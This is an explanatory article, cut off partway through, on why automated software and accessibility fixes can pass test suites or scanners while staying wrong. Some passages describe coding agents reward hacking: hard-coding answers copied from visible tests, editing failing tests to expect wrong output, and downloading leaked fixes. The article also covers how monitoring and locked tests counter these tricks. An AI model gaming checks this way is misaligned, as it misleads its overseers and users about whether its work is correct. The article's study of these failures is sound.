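# When automated fixes pass the check but miss the goal: software repair and accessibility

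## What does it mean to pass a check without reaching the goal?

Automated repair uses software to fix faults in other software. Automated program repair changes source code to fix bugs, and accessibility repair edits web pages and apps so that people with disabilities can use them. In both fields, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each proposed fix. For a program, the checker is usually a test suite, a collection of short programs that each run part of the code and compare its output with the expected output. For a web page, it is usually an accessibility scanner, which applies a list of rules to the page's code. A fix can pass either kind of check and still leave the original fault in place or add a new one.

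### Two small cases

A blind visitor to a web page may use a screen reader, software that turns an interface into speech or braille. In place of an image, the screen reader announces its alt text, the words attached to the image. If a photograph has no alt text, a repair tool may add `alt="image"`. *axe-core*, an open-source scanner from the accessibility company Deque Systems, then reports no error because its rule tests only whether the attribute exists, but the visitor just hears the word "image". Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, use this example to distinguish syntactic faults, where required code is missing, from semantic faults, where the code is present but gives the user no useful information.

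The fix does not even meet the written standard. Most accessibility laws refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes. W3C's *Technique F30* lists "image" among the placeholder texts that fail the WCAG criterion on non-text content.

For the second case, imagine a function that should give the number of days in February and returns 28 for every year:

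```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 28
```

The suite has one test, which calls the function with 2024 and expects 29. A repair tool changes the last line to `return 29`, and the test passes. Leap years make up 97 of every 400 years, so the function was wrong about a quarter of the time before the repair and is now wrong about three quarters of the time. A fault introduced by a repair is called a side effect.

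Both are false acceptances, in which the checker passes a wrong fix. The opposite error, rejecting a correct fix, is called a false rejection. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes tests that hard-code a typo as the expected output, so a program with the correct spelling fails.

"False positive" can mean either of these two errors. People who train coding models use it for a wrong solution that passes the tests, while accessibility testers use it for a reported fault that isn't one. When Deque advertises "zero false positives (bugs notwithstanding)", it is therefore promising no false rejections. The promise doesn't cover false acceptances, and a scanner that reports nothing in doubtful cases will produce more of them.

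The goal of the photograph's alt text, according to W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive*, is to serve "an equivalent purpose" to the picture. A scanner with fixed rules cannot compare purposes, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that cannot be measured directly. Deque University's *Images must have alternate text* includes both the goal and the proxy on one page. The rule description calls for text that conveys an image's purpose and meaning, while the algorithm tests whether there is any text.

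Even people have trouble judging whether the goal has been met. Calò and colleagues asked four experts to mark 324 elements of generated web pages as adequate or not. The experts' agreement had a kappa of about 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed on whether "company logo" is good enough as alt text, and whether a button labelled "Submit" needs more context on a page with a single form. The figure is rough because it comes from only four annotators and nine pages, but it helps explain why toolmakers settle for a rule with a definite answer.

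### The repair loop

A basic repair tool follows the same four steps in either field, and repeats the last three until a fix passes or the tool runs out of attempts.

| Step | Program repair | Accessibility repair |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | At least one test fails | The scanner reports a violation |
| Propose a change | The tool edits the source code | The tool edits the page, for instance by adding alt text or a label |
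| Run the checker | The tool runs the whole test suite | The tool scans the page again |
| Keep or discard | The tool keeps the change if every test passes | The tool keeps the change if the violation has gone |

In this loop, the same checker finds the fault and tests the fix, so it misses any problem outside its rules at both steps.

Tools differ most in the second step. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) sorts the program-repair tools of its day by how they find a patch, meaning a change to the code. Some search through edit templates, at random or with guidance. Others use statistics from existing patches and code to pick likely changes. A third group turns the problem into equations for a constraint solver. Many newer systems are coding agents, language models that read, edit and run code over many steps. Weak tests are a problem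 for all of these tools, because they all keep or reject a patch based on whether it passes the test suite.

Xiong and colleagues call a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test in the suite, and correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". The words "only fixes" rule out side effects. A plausible patch that is not correct, such as `return 29`, is called an overfitting patch because it fits the tests but fails in cases they don't cover.

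To find out which plausible patches are correct, researchers need evidence that the repair tool didn't use. They can compare a patch with the reference fix (often called the gold patch in papers), which is the accepted human fix for the same bug. They can also run held-out tests, which they keep from the tool and use only to judge its result. A developer with an unfixed bug usually has neither a reference fix nor held-out tests.

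A test has an input and an oracle, which decides whether the output is right, and either can be too weak. Xiong and colleagues give a real example of each from Defects4J, a benchmark of bugs in Java programs. In the example of a weak oracle, a charting library's method for drawing charts crashed when the chart had no data. The repair tool jKali inserted a line at the top of the method that makes it return at once, so it never draws anything. Every test still passed because the relevant tests checked only that no crash occurred.

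In the other example, the oracles were sound, but the suite had no input that would distinguish the human fix from the tool's. A text-replacement routine crashed when one of its lists contained an empty entry. The human fix skips such entries. The repair tool Nopol instead made a whole loop run only when an unrelated parameter was true. That parameter was true in all the tests that had passed before the repair and false in all the ones that had failed, and skipping the loop in the failing tests gave the expected output.

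The two opening cases differ in the same way. The February test has an exact oracle but only one input. The scanner examines every image on the page, so its inputs are fine, but its oracle accepts almost any string of letters.

W3C acknowledges this limit in *Image has non-empty accessible name*, a rule for testers and toolmakers. An image passes the rule if its accessible name is not empty, or if the page's author has marked it as decoration. The accessible name is the text that a browser makes available to assistive technology for an element. It can come from alt text or from ARIA, HTML attributes that tell assistive technology an element's role, name and state. Failing the rule means that the page does not satisfy the WCAG criterion, but passing means only that the criterion "needs further testing".

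A repair loop that can only keep or discard a fix cannot handle that third answer. Axe-core also has a third answer, and Deque explains that the scanner returns elements as "incomplete" when it could not be certain and a person has to check. But the sample code in the same documentation, which shows developers how to run the scanner in their ordinary tests, raises an error only when the scanner finds violations. A repair loop that copied that code would treat every incomplete result as a pass.

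An image can also pass the check by being marked as decorative with an empty attribute, `alt=""`, which normally makes screen readers skip it. This is right for a background flourish. For a photograph that carries information, it is arguably worse than `alt="image"`, because the visitor never learns that a picture is there. The photograph still passes the rule on non-empty names, and the companion rule on descriptive names doesn't apply because it covers only images that have a name. W3C notes that an image marked as decorative may not be decorative, "as authors may make mistakes". Repair tools may also mark informative images as decorative by mistake.

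The rule on non-empty names can also fail an image that causes no trouble for people on some browsers, because browsers differ in how they treat an image with an empty `alt` that a keyboard user can reach. Finding out what scanners miss across whole websites requires measurement, which can't be done by examining a single rule.

### Goodhart's law

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. It began as a remark about British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and his early work there included estimating how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relationship looked quite stable, and that the Bank used it to argue for dropping direct limits on bank lending. If the relationship held,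 interest rates alone could control the money supply.

The limits ended in 1971, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Broad money, the measure the Bank had preferred, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and at times they offered such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The relationship still held for a narrower measure of money. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and Goodhart noticed that the failure was almost always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

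He made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which organised the conference, identifies the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. In his version, when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity "for control purposes", the regularity will collapse.

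The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the inspection of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). McIntyre (2000) credits her with this shorter, more general statement of the law, and notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written about it in an essay on accountability a year before her paper.

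Goodhart's law fits automated repair loosely in one respect. Goodhart's banks and borrowers changed their behaviour when the rules changed, but an edit like `return 29` can arise without anyone reacting to a rule. A tool that tries small edits until one passes can keep it simply because it is short and passes. Theorists have since split the law into several formal variants, partly to distinguish such mechanisms.

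### Incomplete checkers and exploited ones

A search tool may produce that same one-line patch by chance, or a coding agent may open the test file, find the number 29 and write it into the function. The patch is identical in both cases, and the checker wrongly accepts it because its tests are incomplete, but only the agent has exploited that incompleteness.

More tests help against the search tool. A test that expects 28 days in February 2023 rules out `return 29`, and one that expects 28 in February 1900 rules out treating every fourth year as a leap year. But an agent that copies answers from the test file can add each new visible test to a lookup table. For that agent, it makes more sense to hold some tests back, lock the test files against editing and record what the agent does.

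*The Verification Horizon* draws this distinction for models in training, where a pass earns the model a reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward in a way the designers did not intend. Ordinary false acceptances arise passively, for example because the tests cover too little, whereas a reward-hacking agent actively uses a leak, such as by fetching the real fix from the internet.

The Qwen Team handles poor tests and leaked fixes separately. It uses a second model as a judge to inspect each training task and filter out those with unclear instructions or tests that do not match the instructions. To prevent leaks, it deletes later commits from the project's history, since those may contain the fix, and cuts network access for tasks that do not need it. It also monitors all of the agent's actions, including the commands it runs and the files it opens.

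The downloaded fix best shows why one remedy cannot replace the other. If the agent copies the human fix faithfully, the patch is correct, so no improvement to the tests will catch it. The mistake is in accepting how the agent got the patch. A user with a broken program might not mind, but this matters a good deal for training, because the reward reinforces looking up answers when the designers wanted debugging.

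Accessibility repair tools can also pass a check either by accident or by exploiting it, though there is less evidence of exploitation. If a tool writes `alt="image"` by accident, a simple rule can catch it. PowerMapper's *Image accessible name uses placeholder Accessibility Checkpoint* describes one against alt text such as "picture" or "spacer". A model pushed to pass the check could switch to an equally uninformative phrase that the rule does not cover. Calò and colleagues warn that training methods that reward high axe-core scores may teach models to write attributes that comply but convey nothing, though they did not test this. They did find that poor alt text made up a fifth of the semantic faults that language-model judges flagged in pages from three commercial models. Nobody had asked those models to pass a scanner, so uninformative alt text is weak evidence that a model is exploiting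 the check.

Coding agents at least leave a log, but it doesn't always show whether the agent took a shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* lists overfitting to visible tests among the shortcuts worth monitoring. Many programmers also work by running the visible tests and adjusting the code until they pass, so a log of those steps may not distinguish overfitting from ordinary programming.

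## Why does a search for passing fixes turn up wrong ones?

How likely a passing fix is to be correct depends on how rare correct fixes are among the candidates, as well as on how strict the tests are. Repair tools try a great many edits, nearly all of them wrong, so even a test suite that accepts only one wrong fix in a hundred can let through more wrong fixes than there are correct ones to find.

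### The chance that a passing fix is correct

Suppose a tool has 100,000 candidate patches for one bug, and 100 of them are correct. The checker accepts all the correct patches and 1% of the 99,900 wrong ones, so 100 correct patches and 999 wrong ones pass. A patch picked at random from those 1,099 has about a 9% chance of being correct.

In general, let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and e the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts. A random candidate is correct and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)e. Dividing p by the total chance of a pass gives the chance that a passing patch is correct:

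```
p / (p + (1 − p)e)
```

In the example, p is 0.001 and e is 0.01, so a passing patch has a 9% chance of being correct. Cutting e to 0.001 raises that chance to 50%. When correct patches are rare, the odds that a passing patch is correct are roughly p to e, so the checker's error rate has to be about as small as the share of correct candidates for a passing patch to have an even chance of being correct. For the same reason, most positive results are false when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

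A scanner rule that accepts any alt text is at the other extreme. In that case e is 1, and the formula reduces to p. If a language model writes good alt text nine times in ten, then nine in ten of the texts that pass are good, the same share as before the scan.

The worked example assumes that correct patches always pass, which is a simplification. *Decided or Open?* (2026) searches archives of patches from repair experiments for copies of the developer's own fix, which ought to pass. On the same bugs, 33.5% of the copies written by OpenAI's GPT-4 were recorded as rejected, but only 2.5% of those from RepairLLaMA, a model trained for program repair. If a third of correct patches fail in the worked example, the chance that a passing patch is correct drops from 9% to about 6%.

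### What more searching changes

A tool that finds no passing patch can simply try more candidates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for what happens then, assuming that the tries are independent. Write s for the chance that a random candidate passes, which is p + (1 − p)e. After N tries, the chance that at least one candidate has passed is 1 − (1 − s)^N. The patch that the tool accepts is correct with probability p/s, as before, so the chance of ending up with a correct fix is:

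```
(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

With p at 0.001 and e at 0.01, a tool that stops at its first passing patch gets these results:

| Candidates tried | No patch passes | Accepts a wrong patch | Accepts a correct patch | Correct share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 50 | 57.5% | 38.6% | 3.9% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 90.5% | 9.1% | 9% |

Going from 50 tries to 500 turns most of the failures into accepted patches, but ten of those patches are wrong for every correct one. The chance of a correct fix never rises above 9%, however long the search runs. A tool that tested all 500 candidates instead of stopping at the first one that passed would find at least one wrong passing patch 99% of the time.

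The constant 9% applies to a single bug. Across many bugs of mixed difficulty, the share of accepted fixes that are wrong grows with the number of tries. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They gave language models up to 200 tries at each exercise, accepted the first solution that passed the original tests, then ran a larger hidden suite on it. The models solved the easy exercises within a few tries, so later passes came mostly from hard ones, where a pass was more likely to be wrong.

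The same effect appears in an invented example with two bugs. The chance e that a wrong candidate passes is still 0.01, and half of the candidates are correct for the easy bug, compared with one in a thousand for the hard one. After one try at each bug, about 97% of accepted patches are correct on average, because the hard bug hardly ever produces a pass. After 500 tries at each, both bugs nearly always have an accepted patch, and 54% of accepted patches are correct.

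So it can be better to stop searching after a certain number of tries. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct solution and subtracted four for a wrong one that passed. With that scoring, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computing time. For the single bug with the 9% ceiling, searching is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong fix is less than a tenth of the benefit from a correct one.

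False rejections matter most when an agent has few attempts. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from real software projects, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt at each. When a language model vetted those patches and discarded the ones it rejected, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

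### Larger search spaces

A tool can find a correct patch only if its search space, the set of edits it can make, contains one. Adding more kinds of edit can bring a correct patch into the search space, but it usually lowers p. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured the effect on SPR and Prophet, two repair tools they had built. Both use edit templates, such as adding a condition to an `if` statement or swapping one variable for another. They search the same patches in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model of past human fixes to put likely patches first.

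The benchmark had 69 bugs from eight open-source programs. Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces of different sizes for each bug and let each search run for up to 12 hours. For 45 of the bugs, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. Most of the other 24 had only one correct patch, and none had more than four.

Wrong patches that passed were far more common than correct ones. In the baseline search space, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for bugs outside the php interpreter, and 7 of them were correct. For php it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute php's higher share of correct patches to its test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the next largest in the benchmark has 773. For three of the php bugs, all the passing patches were correct.

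For bugs outside php, the search space held about 46,000 templates on average. If it contained one correct patch, p would be about 0.00002, almost fifty times lower than in the worked example. This figure is rough because one template can produce several patches.

Long and Rinard then enlarged the space. Instead of editing only the 200 most suspicious statements in the program, the tools could edit 2,000, and they could write more complicated conditions and expressions. Prophet's results for the bugs that had a correct patch in the space were:

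| | Baseline space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| A correct patch passed first | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| Time ran out before any patch passed | 0 | 7 |

Five more bugs had become fixable in principle, but Prophet fixed nine fewer. Faster computers would help with the seven bugs where the tool ran out of time, but not with the 11 where it accepted a wrong patch before reaching a correct one.

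The baseline column looks surprisingly good for a space with so few correct patches. Outside php, a correct patch came first for five of the six bugs that had one, although only 7 of the 2,564 passing patches were correct. The formula applies to tools that draw candidates at random, but Prophet orders them using a model of human fixes, which makes correct patches much more common among the early candidates than in the space as a whole. Long and Rinard calculated how this would affect a developer who read up to ten passing patches per bug and stopped at a correct one. Outside php, she would get correct fixes for five bugs after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order, compared with two bugs after reading about 76 in random order.

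Language models have taken this much further, since they learn from huge amounts of human code. *PracRepair* (2026) describes a repair system that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and is given the location of the fault. It produced a passing patch for 413 bugs in the Java benchmark Defects4J and a correct one for 333 of them, or about 81%, compared with 9%. However, the 333 includes any bug with at least one correct patch, so a developer who took the first passing patch could do worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats Long and Rinard's ratios as specific to the older search tools, but adds that sampling many patches from a language model still gives more chances to find one that exploits a gap in the tests.

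Long searches may add few passing patches. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), most of the passing patches were found within the first 30 of 200 tries, and the researchers cut the limit to 30. If Stroebl and colleagues' explanation carries over from exercises to repair, late passes are also the least trustworthy.

### Repairers that adapt to the checker

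The error rate e depends as much on the wrong fixes that reach the checker as on the checker itself. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, again using a larger test suite to find out which solutions were right. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's code fails on unusual inputs that a short test suite omits, while a weak model's code fails on ordinary ones.

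A stronger model's passing solutions can still be more reliable, because its p is higher too. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing solutions were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Under the formula, both findings can hold. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90% (invented figures), 88% of the weak model's passing solutions would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. But an e measured with last year's model may be much too low for this year's.

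A repairer that gets feedback from the checker can raise e much more. A patch that hard-codes the expected outputs of the visible tests is guaranteed to pass them. In the worked example, if one in ten wrong candidates were of this kind, e would be at least 0.1, and the chance that a passing patch is correct would fall from 9% to 1%, even though the checker would be just as strict as before. Training on the checker's results can teach a repairer to write such patches, and *The Verification Horizon* warns that the gap between tests and intent tends to widen as a result.

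Adding a second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each accept 1% of wrong fixes, independently, then only one wrong fix in 10,000 gets past both, and the share of accepted fixes that are correct in the worked example rises from 9% to 91%. If both accept the same wrong fixes, the share stays at 9%. Iyengar studied eight language models acting as judges of answers to maths problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight models.

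### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The base-rate formula covers only one of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant is closest to the formula. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus random noise, so picking the candidate with the highest proxy score favours lucky noise as well as quality. If noise and quality vary equally and follow bell curves, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in quality. The Nopol patch that Xiong and colleagues describe fits this pattern, because its condition matched the tests by coincidence. Manheim and Garrabrant regard some of this error as unavoidable with any inexact measure, though better tests reduce the noise.

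In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the goal breaks down. Among hand-built web pages, those with fewer scanner errors may well be easier to use. But a tool could reduce the error count to zero by deleting every element that fails a rule, producing a page unlike any of those on which the relationship held. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply when the system enters unfamiliar conditions.

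Causal failures happen when someone changes the proxy directly without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. In software repair, jKali's chart patch is a good match. Normally, the absence of a crash is a sign that the drawing code works. The patch prevents the crash by skipping the drawing, so the absence of a crash no longer indicates that the code works.

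The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. In a familiar story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A coding agent does something similar when it is rewarded for passing tests and edits a failing test to expect the wrong output.

These variants often occur together in real patches. For example, an agent may hard-code an answer because training rewarded it for doing so, and its patch also breaks the causal link between passing the check and working.

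More optimisation can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. Under the base-rate formula, all wrong fixes are equally bad, so extra searching for a single bug only stops improving the odds. But one wrong patch may leave a rare crash in place while another disables a whole feature. If a few passing patches can do enormous damage, searching harder makes the tool more likely to find one.

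### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Could a careful designer write a proxy that never points the wrong way? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this a precise form. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The true reward gives each policy an expected total J₁, and the proxy reward gives it an expected total J₂. The two rewards are hackable if there is any pair of policies, π and π′, for which

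```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)   and   J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
```

Moving from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner.

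Under this definition, a test suite can be an unhackable proxy even though it accepts wrong patches. This happens when each policy is a single fixed patch for the same bug and the suite never rejects a correct patch. A wrong patch such as `return 29` can then tie with the real fix but cannot score above it.

When the repairer is a model whose output varies from run to run, the tests can give a worse model the higher score. Suppose model A writes the correct fix half the time and a failing patch otherwise, while model B always writes `return 29`, which is wrong but passes the tests. B passes in 100% of runs and A in only 50%, although only A ever writes a correct fix.

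Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy for a goal can be hacked. If all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. A proxy that gives every policy the same score can't guide a repair, and nobody has a checker that ranks all policies exactly as the goal does.

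Each expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If policies can vary those frequencies freely, and two sums rank policies differently, then some small change will raise one sum and lower the other. This is still true among policies that score within any fixed distance of the best possible score, so looking only at good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

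The impossibility result does not apply to a finite set of policies. For any such set, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small technical condition that the original theorem left out. A template tool with a fixed list of edits chooses from a finite set, so the theorem covers it. But the theorem shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, and a project's actual test suite may not be one.

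The impossibility result also doesn't show how large the gap is for a given checker. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the two barely differ and no repairer would ever produce either. The definition also counts cases where excellent behaviour gets a low proxy score, and a system optimising for a high score is unlikely to find those. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *The Verification Horizon* cites their work when it calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. How often real tools and models find the gap has to be measured.

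### Why undecidability leaves room for good checks

*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Returning the right number of days in February for every year is one such behaviour, so no general-purpose checker can be perfect even for that.

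But the theorem concerns a single procedure that must handle every program, while a repair tool only has to check one patch at a time. Suppose the February function only has to work for the years 1 to 9999, and its result depends only on the year. A checker can run all 9,999 inputs, compare the results with the calendar, and reject any patch that gives a wrong result or exceeds a time limit. It will never accept a wrong patch. It might reject a correct one that is very slow, but most developers wouldn't mind losing such a patch.

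Using a proof checker involves a similar trade-off on a larger scale. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, though a search may fail to find a valid one in the time allowed. If each patch must come with a proof that it meets a formal specification, e is zero with respect to that specification. Every accepted patch meets it, however small p is, and searching longer only improves the chance of finding a fix.

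Somebody still has to write the specification, and it may leave out something that users need. Rice's theorem is irrelevant to that problem. A proof checker also wouldn't help decide whether "company logo" is adequate alt text, because a proof needs an exact statement of the goal.

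## How often were early repair tools' passing patches wrong?

Early researchers in automated program repair usually counted a bug as repaired once the patched program passed its tests. In 2015, three research groups checked such patches in other ways, and each found that many or most were wrong. Much of this work concerned GenProg, the best-known repair tool of the time.

### GenProg and its 55 repairs

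GenProg, first published in 2009, repairs C programs by imitating biological evolution. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe a version that could handle programs with millions of lines. It works like this:

1. Run the tests and give each statement a weight. Statements that only failing tests reach get a weight of 1, and those that passing tests reach too get 0.1.
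2. Create 40 random patches. Each one deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement, or replaces one statement with a copy of another. The weights guide the choice of place, and all copied code comes from the same program.
3. Score each patch by the tests it passes. Tests that failed before the repair count double. To save time, GenProg runs only a random tenth of the other tests.
4. Pair up high-scoring patches and mix their edits, keeping each edit with a probability of one half. Then add a new random edit to every patch.
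5. Repeat from step 3 until a patch passes the full test suite, or give up after ten rounds or 12 hours.

GenProg never writes a new expression. It relies on the code for a fix already existing somewhere else in the program.

Le Goues and colleagues collected 105 bugs from eight open-source programs by searching the programs' histories for changes that made a failing test pass. GenProg found a passing patch for 55 of them. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average and cost $7.32 in rented computing time. The researchers compared two of the patches closely with the developers' fixes and left a wider study of patch quality for later. They warned that developers must inspect the patches before using them. Other researchers still cited the result as 55 bugs fixed.

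### What the test scripts let through

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded GenProg's published patches and reran the tests. Of the 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test in the suite they had supposedly passed. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches passed every test.

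All 304 came from two programs. One was the php interpreter, which runs PHP code. Its test script was also written in PHP, and GenProg ran that script on the patched interpreter. GenProg then checked only part of the script's status code, and that part is zero both when all the tests pass and when the script crashes. So a patch could pass by breaking the interpreter badly enough to crash the test script. Only 29 of the 196 php patches really passed the tests.

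The other program was libtiff, a collection of tools for processing TIFF images. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the tool exited with code 0, which normally means that it finished without an error. Those scripts didn't compare the tool's output with the expected output, so more test images would not have helped. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 produced incorrect output.

That left 110 plausible patches. Qi and colleagues examined each one and found 5 correct patches, for 2 of the 105 bugs, so 95% of the patches that really passed were wrong. Two of the paper's four authors, Long and Rinard, were developing the rival tools SPR and Prophet, so they had an interest in the result. But the group also published a new test to expose the fault in each wrong patch, so other researchers could check the verdicts by running the tests.

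Both of GenProg's correct repairs deleted an `if` statement, as the developers had done. One removed Python's special handling of two-digit years, which wasn't a bug. The developers had decided to drop the feature. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes like this, which leaves 69, the number of bugs in Long and Rinard's later study of search spaces. The 2012 paper discusses two patches in detail, the Python one and another from a run in which people had told GenProg where to look.

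To find out whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches, Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added their new tests and repeated every run that had ended in a wrong patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none. Its search space probably contained no correct patch for most of these bugs. It also had little to guide its search, because most of the bugs had only one failing test, and a patch could score no better than the original program until it passed that test.

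### Repair by deletion

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making the program leave a function early. In gzip, a file compression program, a test exposed one case it handled incorrectly, but no test used the surrounding feature normally. The patch removed the feature and passed every test, but gzip could no longer decompress non-zero files, a standard use of the program.

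Some deletions were dangerous. One of the libtiff bugs was in a check that protects against integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. In outline, the code was:

```
if would_overflow(size):
    return ERROR
```

The check was badly written and sometimes raised an error when it shouldn't. The suite had a test for these false errors but none in which the check was needed, so deleting the whole check passed every test. The deletion also reopened a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff that let a remote attacker run their own code.

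If nearly all of GenProg's passing patches amounted to deletions, a tool that could only delete might do just as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali, which can delete a statement, insert an early return, or force an `if` condition to be always true or always false. The jKali tool that stopped a chart from being drawn is a Java version of Kali. They compared Kali with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit as GenProg but picks them at random, while AE works through single edits systematically.

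| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 of 105 | 3 |

The comparison of plausible patches somewhat favours Kali, which ran with the corrected test scripts. GenProg's searches stopped as soon as the faulty scripts accepted a patch, and some might otherwise have found one that really passed. But GenProg needed a developer to name the file to edit, while Kali searched the whole program. Even so, Kali, which could only remove or disable code, did at least as well as GenProg, which also copied code and evolved its patches over many rounds.

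Qi and colleagues didn't recommend Kali for fixing bugs either. They suggested using its patches as clues, since many changed the same line or function as the developers' fix.

Deleting a feature can be a reasonable emergency measure. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recall an early case study in which GenProg closed a security hole in php's text-replacement function by disabling the replacement of single characters. They measured the damage using 12,000 past requests to a web server, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. But this result depends on what the server's users requested, and the patch would have been noticed immediately on a site that often replaced single characters.

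ClearView, another tool that Qi and colleagues reviewed, did much better at a narrower task. It observes a program during normal use, learns conditions that usually hold, and intervenes when an attack violates one of them. In one evaluation, a hostile team tried to defeat its patches for ten security holes in the Firefox browser. ClearView blocked the attacks on nine of the holes, and at least four of those nine patches were correct fixes. The patched browser also handled 57 ordinary web pages that the team had chosen and ClearView had not seen. ClearView had information about normal behaviour that GenProg's test suites didn't provide. It also aimed to keep the program running safely during an attack, which doesn't always require a correct fix.

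The problem appeared in Java programs as well as C programs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested GenProg, Kali and the solver-based tool Nopol on 224 Java bugs from Defects4J. The researchers analysed 42 plausible patches by hand and considered only 8 undoubtedly correct.

### Student bugs with two test suites

Judging patches by hand is slow, and experts can disagree. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used held-out tests instead. They collected 998 buggy programs that students submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

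Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the description of the task. For the other, Smith and colleagues used KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to exercise its different branches. They ran it on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand where it missed a branch. In the main experiment, GenProg and RSRepair had to pass the instructor's tests, while the KLEE suite was held out to judge the patches. (The paper calls RSRepair by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair.)

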